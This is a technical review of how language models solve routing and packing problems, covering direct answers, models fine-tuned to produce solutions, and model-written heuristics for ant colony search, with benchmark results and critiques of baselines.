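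On average, twelve models solved 35.4% of the NP-complete statements and 63.8% of the easy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 68.4% and 94.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 62.6% and 90.5%. These results are only indirect evidence of how well models answer in text, because the models wrote Python programs and the 12 pairs of problems include none of the four covered here.

Ten times as much running time raised the score on NP-complete statements by only 3.4 points. Crashes made up 44.1% of the failures on those statements, and many of the crashes came from malformed or truncated code.

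The rewriting lowered the average score on the easy problems from 86.0% to 56.4%, and on the NP-complete ones from 61.4% to 41.9%. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that part of the original difference between the two classes came from familiar textbook phrasing. The size of the drop is less informative, because the rewriting continued until models failed. The costumes in EHOP are ordinary stories that were not selected for difficulty, and they mostly lower scores by less.

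None of these studies includes direct-answer scores for a model released since mid-2026. The most recent scores are for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

### Large instances in parts

A map with thousands of places is too much for a model to solve in one go. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAGON*, therefore had models improve a large solution piece by piece:

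1. A simple heuristic builds a complete solution.
2. A model reads it and chooses a part that looks improvable.
3. A program freezes everything else and turns it into conditions, such as edges that the new route has to include.
4. A model writes a new solution for the chosen part. If the answer breaks a rule, the model gets it back with a note on what was wrong.
5. The program puts the new part into the full solution if it is better, and occasionally if it is slightly worse.

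The process repeats until five attempts in a row bring no improvement or an hour has passed. Programs build the starting solution and check every step, so the result does not come purely from the model's direct answers.

With GPT-4o (2024), the average gap was 12.24% on 77 TSPLIB maps with 50 to about 20,000 cities, and 20.15% on 19 vehicle routing instances from CVRPLib. An earlier method, in which a model combines and rewrites whole tours, had an average gap of 820% on the TSPLIB maps with up to 500 cities and returned no tour for those with more than 2,000. Among four models, o3 had the smallest gaps but wrote by far the most tokens.

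Splitting the problem keeps answers feasible on maps where other prompting methods fail, but the answers are of modest quality. The travelling salesman runs start from random insertion, which adds cities in random order, placing each where it lengthens the tour least. This rule alone usually gives tours around 10% longer than the optimum, so the model may have contributed little to the final tour. On random maps, a plain 2-opt search usually gets closer to the optimum than these runs did.

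Chen and colleagues also report that OR-Tools found no feasible solution to any of the 19 vehicle routing instances within the time limit. This was probably because of how it was set up for the *DRAGON* comparison, since it found good solutions within a minute in tests by CVRPLib's organisers. Those tests, however, used instances with only 100 customers.

Multiple knapsack is the third of this report's four problems that *DRAGON* covers, in the assignment version with 10 to 100 bags. The gap stayed below 0.5% on all ten instances. On the largest, with about three million variables, Google's exact solver CP-SAT ran out of time with a gap of around 3%. That instance has 100 bags and so some 30,000 items, which together weigh about 50 times what the bags can hold. With so many light and valuable items, taking those with the most value per unit of weight first would also fill the bags almost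 perfectly, so the small gap is weak evidence of the model's skill at packing.

### How written answers fail, and how a checker finds out

One of NLCO's small vehicle routing instances can illustrate the main kinds of failure. In the prompt, a grocery shop sends out vans that carry up to 100 units each, and the usual vehicle routing rules apply. The model should answer with a list of routes.

| Place | A (shop) | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
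|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (0, 71) | (62, 6) | (71, 8) | (62, 90) | (76, 9) | (87, 59) | (70, 0) | (100, 31) | (75, 100) | (68, 98) |
| Order | – | 12 | 24 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 4 | 24 | 19 | 2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), told to think step by step, answered with the routes A-G-B-C-E-H-F-A and A-D-I-J-A and calculated a total length of 436.96. A checker confirms that the routes visit each house once, adds up the orders on each route, which come to 97 and 24, and calculates a total length of 437.0 from the coordinates. The answer is feasible but not optimal. Visiting B before G on the first route reduces the total to 425.9, so the model's answer is at least 2.6% longer than the best one.

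The table shows how the same checker would treat three other answers. The last column gives the gap to 425.9 that a scorer would record if it measured only the length.

| Answer | What the checker finds | Length | Gap from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's routes without H | H is missing | 424.7 | −0.3% |
| One van, A-B-G-C-E-H-F-I-J-D-A | a load of 121 in a van that holds 100 | 301.3 | −29.3% |
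| DeepSeek's routes with a stated total of 426 | the true length is 437.0 | 437.0 | 2.6% |

**Missed or repeated places.** On NLCO's large set, an average of 9% of answers to the travelling salesman problem were infeasible. An answer is infeasible only if it misses, repeats or invents a city, or if it is unfinished or unreadable, so at most 9% missed or repeated a city. Tso and colleagues found many invented names in a different problem, bin packing, where models kept putting items into bins that did not exist.

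**Overloaded vehicles.** Jiang and colleagues count overloaded vehicles together with overfull knapsacks and other exceeded budgets, and give no separate figure for them. Across all 43 problems, these violations made up 9.2% of the infeasible answers, compared with 31.7% for broken timing rules, mostly in scheduling. On the large set, 85% of vehicle routing answers were feasible, compared with 91% for the travelling salesman problem, and overloads may account for part of that difference.

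**Wrong sums.** Tso and colleagues asked models to state the value of their own solutions. Each model got the value wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, with a median error between 3.8% and 20.9%. Some of the largest errors came from confusing units, such as writing a return of 0.1057 as 105.7. A wrong total in the final answer does no harm if a program recalculates it. A wrong sum in the working can do more damage, because it may lead the model to discard the better of two routes or overload a van. The checker then detects the bad route or the overload, but not the wrong sum that caused it.

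**Stopping early.** A checker can measure the gap but not explain it, so finding an early stop requires reading the model's working. In the grocery example, DeepSeek-V3.2 compared three orders for the first van and one plan with three vans, then chose the best of these. On an instance with 18 houses, it wrote, "Given time, I'll try a sensible manual split", and moved on without calculating most of the distances between houses. Early stopping is consistent with the token counts for the travelling salesman and vehicle routing problems, which fell slightly from the medium to the large set, but nobody has measured how often it happens across the benchmark.

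Some models run out of tokens before they reach an answer. In NLCO, 12.6% of the infeasible answers were cut off this way. In ConstraintBench, it happened on 18 of 1,200 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13 of the 22 missing or unreadable answers there, which Tso and colleagues attribute to long reasoning that used up its token budget.

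## Models trained to produce solutions

The models in the previous section learned from general text, without special training in routing or packing. Researchers have also trained small open models on these problems, by showing them a solver's answers or rewarding them for good answers of their own. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the most detailed case in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on seven problems, including the travelling salesman, orienteering and vehicle routing problems but no form of knapsack. They call the system LLMCoSolver in their code.

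### How LLMCoSolver learns

A program scatters 10 to 100 places over a map of 1,000 by 1,000 units, either evenly or around two or three centres, and writes the map out as text. The text contains the problem statement and each place's coordinates, its two nearest neighbours and the distances to them. The neighbours serve as hints, because good routes often use the edges to them. Removing these hints raises the final gap only slightly, from 1.07% to 1.17% on the travelling salesman problem and from 1.85% to 2.47% on orienteering. The orienteering routes don't have to return to the depot, so their prizes can't be compared with those on the usual round-trip instances.

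Specialised solvers then produce the answers to copy, LKH-3 for the travelling salesman and vehicle routing problems and EA4OP for orienteering, on 500,000 instances of each problem. An answer consists only of the route and its length or prize, with no working. Supervised training makes the solver's answer more probable, one token at a time, by minimising

loss = − the sum of log P(next token | the prompt and the answer so far).

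After this stage the model often breaks a limit, but only slightly. Jiang and colleagues found that its infeasible orienteering routes were on average 2.8% too long and its infeasible vehicle routes exceeded the capacity by 5.2%. Optimal routes use nearly all of a limit, so a model that copies them with small errors will easily exceed it.

Reinforcement learning is meant to correct this. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For vehicle routing, the score is the sum of these parts:

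- 0.2 if the program can read the answer;
- 0.1 if the routes start at the depot;
- 0.1 if they visit every customer exactly once;
- 0.6 if no vehicle is overloaded;
- 1/(1 + gap) for the quality of the routes.

A feasible answer with a gap of 5% scores 1.95, and one with a gap of 20% scores 1.83. An overload takes off at least 0.6, so staying within the capacity matters far more for the score than shortening the routes. This stage uses at most 3,200 further instances.

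For each new instance, the finished model samples eight answers, and a program keeps the best feasible one. The table shows the share of feasible answers and their average gap after each stage.

| Stage | Travelling salesman | Orienteering | Vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, one answer | 89%, gap 2.30% | 54%, gap 2.32% | 59%, gap 6.02% |
| With reinforcement learning, one answer | 91%, gap 2.32% | 92%, gap 4.25% | 80%, gap 8.27% |
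| The same, best of eight answers | 100%, gap 1.07% | 100%, gap 1.85% | 100%, gap 4.53% |

Reinforcement learning made many more answers feasible but raised the average gaps on orienteering and vehicle routing. Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger gaps mostly to instances that the model previously failed and that now count towards the average. More cautious routes probably also contributed on orienteering. The average distance left under the limit, counting overshoots as negative, grew from 32 to 195 units, and unused distance often means a missed prize.

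### Results by size and against simple rules

These are average gaps on 100 instances of each size, with the best of eight answers for LLMCoSolver:

| Problem | Method | 10–30 places | 40–60 places | 70–100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | LLMCoSolver | 0.14% | 0.70% | 1.34% |
| | OR-Tools | 0.82% | 2.59% | 3.59% |
| | Farthest insertion with local search | 2.27% | 4.41% | 4.86% |
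| Orienteering | LLMCoSolver | 1.47% | 2.04% | 2.10% |
| | Tsiligirides, best of 1,280 routes | 3.85% | 9.54% | 13.80% |
| Vehicle routing | LLMCoSolver | 1.70% | 4.57% | 7.24% |
| | OR-Tools | 3.60% | 7.87% | 8.84% |
| | Savings method | 3.95% | 5.67% | 6.12% |

All of LLMCoSolver's final answers in the table were feasible. On the largest vehicle routing instances, however, a version of the savings method from the 1960s did better until LLMCoSolver generated 16 answers, which gave a gap of 6.04%. With 64 answers, the gap was 4.30%. OR-Tools is also a weaker baseline than it could be, since its gap here is close to its gap in automatic mode in the tests by Xiu and colleagues.

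Sampling more answers improves feasibility faster than quality. On the largest vehicle routing instances, 72% of single answers were feasible and 91% of pairs contained a feasible one, about what two independent attempts would give. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that if gaps followed an exponential distribution, the best of N answers would on average have 1/N of the gap of one answer. On the largest travelling salesman instances, 64 answers cut LLMCoSolver's gap only to about a fifth, from 3.41% to 0.73%. The answers come from the same model and probably share many of its mistakes.

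The comparison with untrained models is less informative. GPT-4o produced a feasible tour on 39% of the travelling salesman instances, with a gap of 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so on 91%, with a gap of 306%. Both models' prompts included a random feasible solution as an example. A random tour of 55 cities is about five times as long as the best one, a gap of nearly 400%, so o3-mini may often have returned something close to the example. Newer untrained models do better, as the NLCO scores in the previous section show.

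Performance changed little on clustered maps. With seven clusters, the gap was 1.41% for the travelling salesman problem, 1.89% for orienteering and 5.12% for vehicle routing, but this was a mild test because the training maps already included clusters. Five TSPLIB maps with 51 to 76 cities were harder, with an average gap of 2.7%, about four times the gap on random maps of similar size. Jiang and colleagues tested no maps with more than 100 places, so their results don't show whether the method works on larger ones.

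### Adding a picture or a repair step

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization*, gave the model a drawing of each instance as well as the text. The drawing shows the places and links each to its two nearest neighbours. The gap fell from 7.24% to 5.53% on the largest vehicle routing instances, and from 1.34% to 1.21% on the largest travelling salesman instances. But the new system builds on Qwen3-VL, a newer model than Qwen2.5-7B, so the drawing may not account for all of the improvement. The new system also took 34 seconds per instance on average, compared with 10.

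The reported gaps cover only feasible answers, so they leave out some failures. On small orienteering instances, 92% of answers came within 10% of the reference, and the average gap was 0.59%. If the other 8% had all been feasible, their gaps of at least 10% would have raised the average to at least 0.8%, so some of them must have been infeasible.

Liu and colleagues use ordinary code to make answers feasible. Their system, FALCON, blocks tokens that would break the answer format, and a program then corrects any remaining rule violations by inserting missing cities, splitting overloaded routes and dropping the stops with the least prize for their distance. Without the repairs, 94% of travelling salesman answers and 85% of vehicle routing answers were feasible. With the repairs, all were feasible, and the average gap rose only from 0.89% to 0.92% for travelling salesman and from 3.41% to 3.52%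 for vehicle routing.

FALCON also changes the training. After learning to imitate a solver, the model samples several answers to an instance and learns to prefer the best one to each of the others, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. Without this stage, the vehicle routing gap was 5.89% instead of 3.52%.

### Forge: learning from rewards alone

In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) use NP-hard problems mainly to train reasoning. Their ten tasks include the travelling salesman problem and the single knapsack problem, but not vehicle routing, orienteering or either multiple knapsack problem. The model, again a version of Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It learns only from a reward, without seeing a solver's routes, on 15,000 examples that go from easy to hard three times.

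The reward is 1 for a readable answer and −1 for an unreadable one, plus a second part that depends on the solution. An infeasible solution subtracts 1.5. A feasible one adds its quality ratio, which is the heuristic's length divided by the model's in minimisation problems and the model's value divided by the heuristic's in maximisation problems. On the six-city map, with 22 km as the reference, a tour that skips a city would earn −0.50, the 26 km tour 1.85 and the 22 km tour 2.00, so nearly all of the possible gain comes from making the tour valid.

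On 1,000 test instances, the trained model gave feasible answers 93.1% of the time, with an average quality ratio of 46.6%, counting infeasible answers as zero. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 62.1% and 36.2%. (Li and colleagues give lower figures for GPT-4o in their abstract, but those are the untrained Qwen model's results.) OpenAI's o3 gave feasible answers 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the trained model, but its average quality ratio was much higher, at 76.9%.

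Dividing the quality ratio by the feasibility rate gives the average quality of the feasible answers alone. The table shows this average for planning tasks (the travelling salesman problem and finding long cycles in a network) and selection tasks (the knapsack problem and two other subset problems).

| Model | Planning: feasible | Planning: quality when feasible | Selection: feasible | Selection: quality when feasible |
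|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 3.5% | 29% | 26.7% | 57% |
| Forge | 98.2% | 29% | 93.7% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training | 22.0% | 76% | 68.0% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 57% | 14.7% | 63% |
| o3 | 74.0% | 88% | 87.4% | 100% |

On the planning tasks, training made almost every answer valid but did not make valid answers better. The comparison is rough because the untrained figure comes from only about seven answers, but 29% is low regardless. In a separate run on the travelling salesman problem alone, every tour was valid and the ratio was again 29%, so the tours were more than three times as long as the heuristic's. The model may have learned to list every city once while largely ignoring the distances. In these instances, the distances between cities are random, not calculated from positions on a map. If they ranged from 10 to 100, for example, a tour in random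 order would average 55 per leg, and it would score 29% if the heuristic's tour averaged 16. The heuristic could plausibly do that, because each of 50 cities would have about five others within a distance of 20.

Knapsack results are a weak measure of solution quality. In the test instances, every item is worth between 1.2 and 1.6 per unit of weight, so any packing that fills the bag reaches at least 75% of the optimum.

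Grading the reward by solution quality did matter. With a reward that only distinguished valid from invalid answers, the model reached 86.6% feasibility but a quality ratio of only 17.8%. Li and colleagues explain that valid answers are easy to find, so a fixed reward for them encourages poor ones.

*NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team, has the same ten tasks and identical scores for the trained model, so it is not independent confirmation.

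### Whether the skill carries over

Li and colleagues also tested the trained models on five unrelated benchmarks, two in mathematics and one each in logic, science questions and following instructions. The table gives the average score and the scores on two of the benchmarks.

| Training | Average of five | MATH-500 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Ten NP-hard tasks, graded reward | 53.6 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
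| Ten NP-hard tasks, valid-or-not reward | 51.1 | 73.0 | 78.3 |
| Travelling salesman only, graded reward | 52.9 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics only | 53.9 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| NP-hard tasks and mathematics | 54.2 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's solutions | 38.4 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that optimisation training builds a transferable habit of proposing solutions and refining them. The gains were small, and training on mathematics gave slightly larger ones. The 4.1-point gain on the science questions amounts to eight more correct answers out of 198. The largest gain was in following instructions, and a reward that checked only whether solutions were valid produced most of it. This fits a simpler explanation, that the model learned to obey stated rules and answer in the required form.

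The supervised model's sharp drop doesn't show that copying a solver harms general ability, because that model copied a larger language model's long written reasoning, and training changed all of its parameters. LLMCoSolver copied short routes, and training changed only about 2% of its parameters.

### Imitation, search or format

Imitation of a solver best explains LLMCoSolver's results. The model writes a tour of 80 cities without intermediate steps and usually comes within 2% of the optimum, which it could not do by learning the answer format alone. It can't search within a single answer, because it can't change a city it has already written. Any search comes from the program that compares its eight answers. Imitation doesn't explain why orienteering feasibility rose from 54% to 92% in the reinforcement stage, when training includes no solver routes. The reward probably taught the model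 to leave a margin under the length limit.

Learning the format and rules explains most of Forge's planning results, since validity rose from 3.5% to 98.2% with no gain in quality. It explains less well why the graded reward produced much better answers than the valid-or-not reward. A general search habit would explain that difference, but it should also have produced shorter tours, and there is no sign of that in the planning results. The better selection answers could come from such a habit or from simply filling the knapsack.

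Further tests would separate these explanations more clearly. If the model has learned to search, its written working should compare more alternatives after training, and its optimality gap should shrink when it has more room to write. If it has learned to imitate, its quality should fall quickly on maps larger than those in training. Testing it on reworded problems, like those of Duchnowski and colleagues, would also help, because LLMCoSolver was trained and tested with the same fixed prompt for each type of problem. Jiang and colleagues present everyday language as an advantage over ordinary solvers, but their tests don't show that the model can handle a request in a user's own words.

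### Compared with running the solver

On the travelling salesman problem, the Concorde solver is faster than LLMCoSolver and finds better tours. LLMCoSolver took 11.7 seconds per instance to generate eight answers on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and had an optimality gap of 1.07%. Concorde usually finds the proven optimum for 100 random cities in a fraction of a second.

On vehicle routing, Jiang and colleagues found that HGS beat their LKH-3 reference solutions by 0.19% on average, so LLMCoSolver's gap to HGS is about 4.7%. LLMCoSolver comes closest to its teacher on orienteering, where its gap was 1.85% and that of the teacher, EA4OP, was 1.60% in the same comparison. EA4OP also produced the reference solutions, so its 1.60% gap suggests that they vary from run to run and are not all optimal.

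The model beats Gurobi when both have about 11 seconds. Its gap is 4.5% on vehicle routing, compared with 35% for Gurobi, and 1.9% on orienteering, compared with 22%. This mostly reflects the choice of program. For vehicle routing, Gurobi received a formulation with a separate set of variables for each vehicle. Swapping two identical vehicles then produces an equivalent solution that the solver has to handle separately, so it repeats a lot of work.

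The supervised stage of training took about 65 hours for one of the scheduling problems. Before that, the solver has to produce the 500,000 answers. In the runs by Kool and colleagues, LKH-3 took about two and a half minutes per instance with 100 customers. At that speed, producing the answers for vehicle routing alone would take around 20,000 processor-hours. The true figure is probably lower, since most of the training instances are smaller.

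## Models that write a rule for a fixed search

LLMCoSolver and Forge produce routes and packings themselves. Other language models write only a short function before testing, and an ordinary search program then uses it on every test instance. The model never sees those instances. Most of this research uses ant colony optimisation, where the four problems most often appear together.

### Ant colony optimisation

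Marco Dorigo and colleagues developed the method in the 1990s. On the travelling salesman problem, a simulated ant starts in one city and moves from city to city at random until it has visited them all. Two numbers on each edge influence its choices. One is a desirability score, η(i,j), which a rule calculates from the instance before the search starts, for example 1 divided by the distance. The other is the pheromone, τ(i,j), which starts out equal on all edges and grows on edges that short tours use. An ant in city i moves to city j with probability

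P(j) = τ(i,j)^α · η(i,j)^β / S,

where S is the sum of τ(i,l)^α · η(i,l)^β over all cities l that the ant may still visit. The exponents α and β control how much the pheromone and the score count. Ye and colleagues set both to 1 in *DeepACO*.

In the version that Gungordu and colleagues describe, each round has three steps:

1. Every ant builds a complete tour.
2. A fixed share of the pheromone evaporates from every edge.
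3. Every ant adds 1/L to the pheromone on the edges it used, where L is the length of its tour.

After the last round, the program returns the shortest tour that any ant has found.

On the six-city map, with 1/distance as the score, an ant at D first goes to A with probability 27%, to C or F with 20% each, and to B or E with 16% each. Suppose the pheromone starts at 1 on every edge, two ants return with the 26 km and 22 km tours from the earlier example, and a tenth of the original pheromone evaporates. A–B, which both tours use, now has a pheromone level of 0.984. D–C, which only the shorter tour uses, has 0.945, and D–A, which only the longer one uses, has 0.938. An edge in neither tour has 0.9. These small differences grow over many rounds as more ants follow the same edges.

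For the other problems, only the limits on an ant's choices change. In vehicle routing, it can go to a customer whose order still fits or return to the depot. In orienteering, it can go only to places from which it can still get back in time, and in the knapsack problem it can take only items that fit. These limits make every finished answer feasible, however bad the rule is, so these papers report no feasibility rates.

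### What the model writes for each problem

The model writes only the function that calculates the desirability scores. The table shows the function's inputs and outputs, the usual hand-written rule, and the best rule from *ReEvo* by Ye and colleagues, the first paper to use a language model for this task on all four problems. "Knapsack" here means the multidimensional version. The table leaves out factors in the evolved rules that don't affect an ant's choice.

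| Problem | Function receives | Function returns | Hand-written rule | Best rule from ReEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | distances | a score per edge | 1 / distance | e^(−8z), where z measures how long the edge is compared with others |
| Vehicle routing | distances, coordinates, orders, capacity | a score per edge | 1 / distance | distance of the next customer from the depot / distance^4 |
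| Knapsack | values, weights under each limit | a score per item | value / summed weight | value^3 / (largest weight × summed weight × spread of the weights) |
| Orienteering | prizes, distances, length limit | a score per edge | prize / distance | (prize / distance)^3 |

All four evolved rules are steeper versions of the hand-written ones. In the six-place orienteering example, an ant at D has a 34% chance of going to F, the place with the largest prize, under the hand-written rule and a 61% chance under the evolved one. Tsiligirides had already used a steeper rule in 1984, raising the same ratio to the fourth power.

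The vehicle routing function is about forty lines long, and much of it has no effect. It multiplies the scores by several factors that depend only on the ant's current position, so they are the same for every possible next customer and cancel out in the formula for P(j). It also gives a score of zero to pairs of customers whose orders don't fit in one vehicle, but this never happens because no order in these instances exceeds 9 units and a vehicle holds 50. The function therefore ignores order sizes when an ant moves between customers, although it appears to account for them.

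The travelling salesman and knapsack rules came from runs with the disguised prompt described earlier, so the model could not look up a rule by the problem's name. It could still try familiar operations on the numbers.

### ReEvo's loop

ReEvo uses a language model in two roles, a generator that writes functions and a reflector that comments on them. GPT-3.5 Turbo played both roles by default. One run works as follows:

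1. The generator writes 30 functions from a description of the problem and a simple example rule.
2. A program runs each function inside the ant search on a few small training instances and records the average result.
3. The loop picks random pairs of working functions with different scores.
4. The reflector reads each pair, with the better function marked, and writes a hint of fewer than 20 words.
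5. The generator uses the pair and the hint to write a new function.
6. The reflector combines the new hints with the older ones into general advice of fewer than 50 words.
7. The generator uses this advice to write several variations of the best function so far.

The program scores each new function as in step 2 and repeats the loop until it has scored 100 functions. A run costs about $0.06 in model fees and takes between two minutes and several hours.

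To test the reflector, Ye and colleagues had the model rewrite functions 40 times in a row, in three runs, for maps with 50 cities. The average function led to tours of length 6.53 with the reflector's hints and 12.08 without them, which is more than twice the optimal length of about 5.70. Poor functions are common, so the loop depends on scoring each one and discarding the bad ones.

### Scores on the four problems

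In the original tests, ReEvo's rules beat the hand-written rules on all four problems at every size. On three of the problems, they also beat DeepACO, the neural network that replaces the same scores, even at the size on which it had trained. Those results came from the best function of three runs.

When Gungordu and colleagues averaged three runs instead, DeepACO did better than ReEvo on every problem except the knapsack. The table gives the average length, value or prize in their tests, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the functions. PathWise is their own method.

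| Problem | Size | Hand-written | DeepACO | ReEvo | PathWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman (shorter is better) | 50 | 6.14 | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.87 |
| | 100 | 9.19 | 8.16 | 8.35 | 8.33 |
| Vehicle routing (shorter is better) | 50 | 13.36 | 8.86 | 9.48 | 9.35 |
| | 100 | 22.59 | 15.03 | 16.75 | 16.57 |
| Knapsack (higher is better) | 100 | 21.26 | 21.65 | 22.02 | 22.04 |
| | 300 | 53.64 | 56.25 | 57.05 | 57.88 |
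| Orienteering (higher is better) | 50 | 14.13 | 15.13 | 14.76 | 14.92 |
| | 200 | 49.56 | 53.61 | 51.60 | 54.12 |

The paper measures gaps from the best method on each test set, so DeepACO has a gap of 0.00% on 100 cities even though its tours are about 5% longer than the average optimal length of 7.76.

Lv and colleagues measure gaps against reference solutions, which makes their results easier to interpret. Their references for the travelling salesman and orienteering problems agree closely with the averages given earlier for random instances. For the ReEvo results in the table, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) wrote the functions. The last two columns show AHD Agent, Lv and colleagues' own system.

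| Problem | Size | Hand-written | DeepACO | ReEvo, 100 functions | AHD Agent, 12 to 14 functions | AHD Agent, 100 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 100 | 29.5% | – | 7.3% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| | 200 | 43.3% | – | 14.5% | 12.7% | 12.5% |
| Vehicle routing | 100 | 135.9% | – | 36.2% | 30.7% | 23.2% |
| | 200 | 116.6% | – | 42.0% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| Knapsack | 100 | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
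| | 300 | 8.1% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Orienteering | 50 | 16.0% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| | 200 | 41.4% | 14.7% | 18.3% | 12.8% | 10.5% |

The hand-written baseline performed very differently in the two papers. On orienteering with 200 places, it collected an average prize of 36.7 in the tests by Lv and colleagues and 49.6 in those by Gungordu and colleagues, while DeepACO collected nearly the same prize in both, 53.3 and 53.6. Either the baseline rule or the search settings must have differed, so improvements over "the hand-written rule" are not comparable from one paper to the next.

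Older methods that use no language model also compare well with these results. On vehicle routing instances with 70 to 100 customers, the savings method from the 1960s had a gap of about 6% in the LLMCoSolver tests, compared with 23% for the best rule here. On orienteering with 100 places, Lv and colleagues report gaps of 12.4% for ReEvo and 6.6% for AHD Agent with 100 functions. Tsiligirides' method had a gap of 8.1% on the same kind of instances in tests by Kool and colleagues.

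### A small model trained to write rules

ReEvo's loop controls when the model writes, what it reads and which functions it combines, whereas in AHD Agent the model controls these steps itself. At each turn, it can submit a function for scoring, request statistics about the training instances, check how similar its new code is to earlier attempts, or finish.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, to do this by reinforcement learning. The reward was the final function's improvement over a baseline rule, or −1.5 if the function crashed or gave an infeasible solution, or −2 if the model wrote no code. Training used only the travelling salesman and vehicle routing problems. Half the tasks used the ant search, and in the other half the function chose each next stop directly. The researchers held out orienteering, the knapsack problem and bin packing for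 testing.

The trained model did better than DeepACO on the held-out orienteering and knapsack problems when it could score 100 functions, but worse on bin packing. Its gap on orienteering fell from 24.5% to 8.9% as training covered more kinds of task in the same number of steps. Training also reduced the gap much more than the tools other than scoring did. On vehicle routing with ant colony optimization, the average gap was 30.0% for the trained model with all tools, 33.2% for the trained model with only the scoring tool, and 125.8% for the untrained model.

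The held-out problems resemble the training problems because they use the same ant search and need the same kind of function. ReEvo's rules show that making the textbook ratio steeper helps on all of them, so a model that learned to do this on routes would also improve on knapsacks. A stronger test would hold out the search method as well. Lv and colleagues did this in one case, a continuous optimisation task with no ants or routes. The trained model's average gap was 1.8%, compared with 2.9% for the best hand-written rule.

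GPT-4o did badly with the same freedom. On orienteering it submitted only about seven functions before stopping, and its gap with 200 places was 38.3%, barely better than the hand-written rule's 41.4%. When ReEvo's loop made it continue to 100 functions, its gap was 17.2%.

A run of the trained model costs less than a cent with 12 to 14 functions and three to four cents with 100. ReEvo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash costs three to seven cents. These figures exclude training, which used four data-centre graphics processors.

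### Elaborate loops and stronger models

PathWise adds more planning to the loop by recording how each function came from earlier ones. One model reads this record, chooses which functions to build on and describes in words what to change. A second model writes the code, and two more comment on the plan and the code. On a travelling salesman task in which the function picks each next city, removing both commenting models raised the gap on 50 cities from 9.7% to 14.9%.

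Gungordu and colleagues gave every method 500 functions per run and report that PathWise reduced the gap on the knapsack problem by 89% on average compared with other language-model loops. This figure is so large partly because they measured the knapsack gap against PathWise's own results. With GPT-4o-mini, PathWise's packings were worth 0.1% more than ReEvo's on 100 items and 1.5% more on 300.

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-nano, a newer reasoning model, made almost no difference to PathWise but made ReEvo worse. ReEvo's tours through 100 cities grew from 8.35 to 8.94 with more reasoning and to 9.35 with little reasoning, which is longer than the hand-written rule's 9.19.

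*SimpleEvol* (September 2026) is a larger study of how loops use stronger models. Ten models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, ran in each of four loops, with three runs per combination and 820 functions per run. Of the four problems, the study covers only the travelling salesman, where the function picks each next city, and vehicle routing with ants. In the simplest loop, also called SimpleEvol, one model writes a function, reads its score, running time and any error message, and tries again. Every five attempts, it summarises what it has learned in at most 300 words, and the summary replaces the older history.

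The study measures a model's strength by its scores on four general benchmarks relative to GPT-4o-mini, which has a strength of 1.00. GPT-5-mini has a strength of 2.68. A loop's performance is 1 divided by its average gap, and its conversion efficiency is the slope of a line fitted through the results for its ten models.

| Loop | Complexity score | Slope, travelling salesman | Slope, vehicle routing |
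|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

If a loop's gap on the travelling salesman problem is 10%, a slope of 2.19 means that one more unit of strength lowers the gap to about 8.2%, while ReEvo's slope lowers it only to 9.2%. With GPT-5-mini on 100 cities, SimpleEvol's gap to near-optimal tours was 6.5% and ReEvo's was 10.1%. Their vehicle routing gaps on 100 customers, 4.3% and 6.0%, are smaller only because they are measured against DeepACO's solutions. In tests by Gungordu and colleagues, DeepACO's routes for 100 customers averaged 15.03, about 18% longer than the reference solutions of Lv and colleagues.

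These results suggest that stronger models gain less from elaborate loops, but a ranking of four loops can't show that complexity is the cause. The complexity score sums the number of modules, the number of kinds of model call and the logarithm of the total number of calls, so it doesn't identify which part of a loop limits a model's performance. The comparison did not include PathWise, which is more elaborate than ReEvo. The simple loop also depends on its few fixed parts. With GPT-4.1-nano, its gap on 50 cities rose from 10.0% to 14.6% when the best function so far was left out of the prompt.

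The travelling salesman part of the study took about 118,000 model calls and cost $1,272, or roughly $11 per run. That is more than 100 times the cost of one of ReEvo's original runs, mostly because of more expensive models and eight times as many functions.

### Putting the rule inside a stronger search

The search around the rule can affect the score more than the rule does. Ye and colleagues also had the model write rules that score how undesirable each edge is, for use in guided local search. This search improves a tour until it gets stuck, then penalises some of the tour's edges so that it tries others. On 200 cities, the gap was 0.284% with a hand-written rule and 0.216% with ReEvo's rule. With ants, ReEvo's gap on 200 cities was 14.5% in tests by Lv and colleagues.

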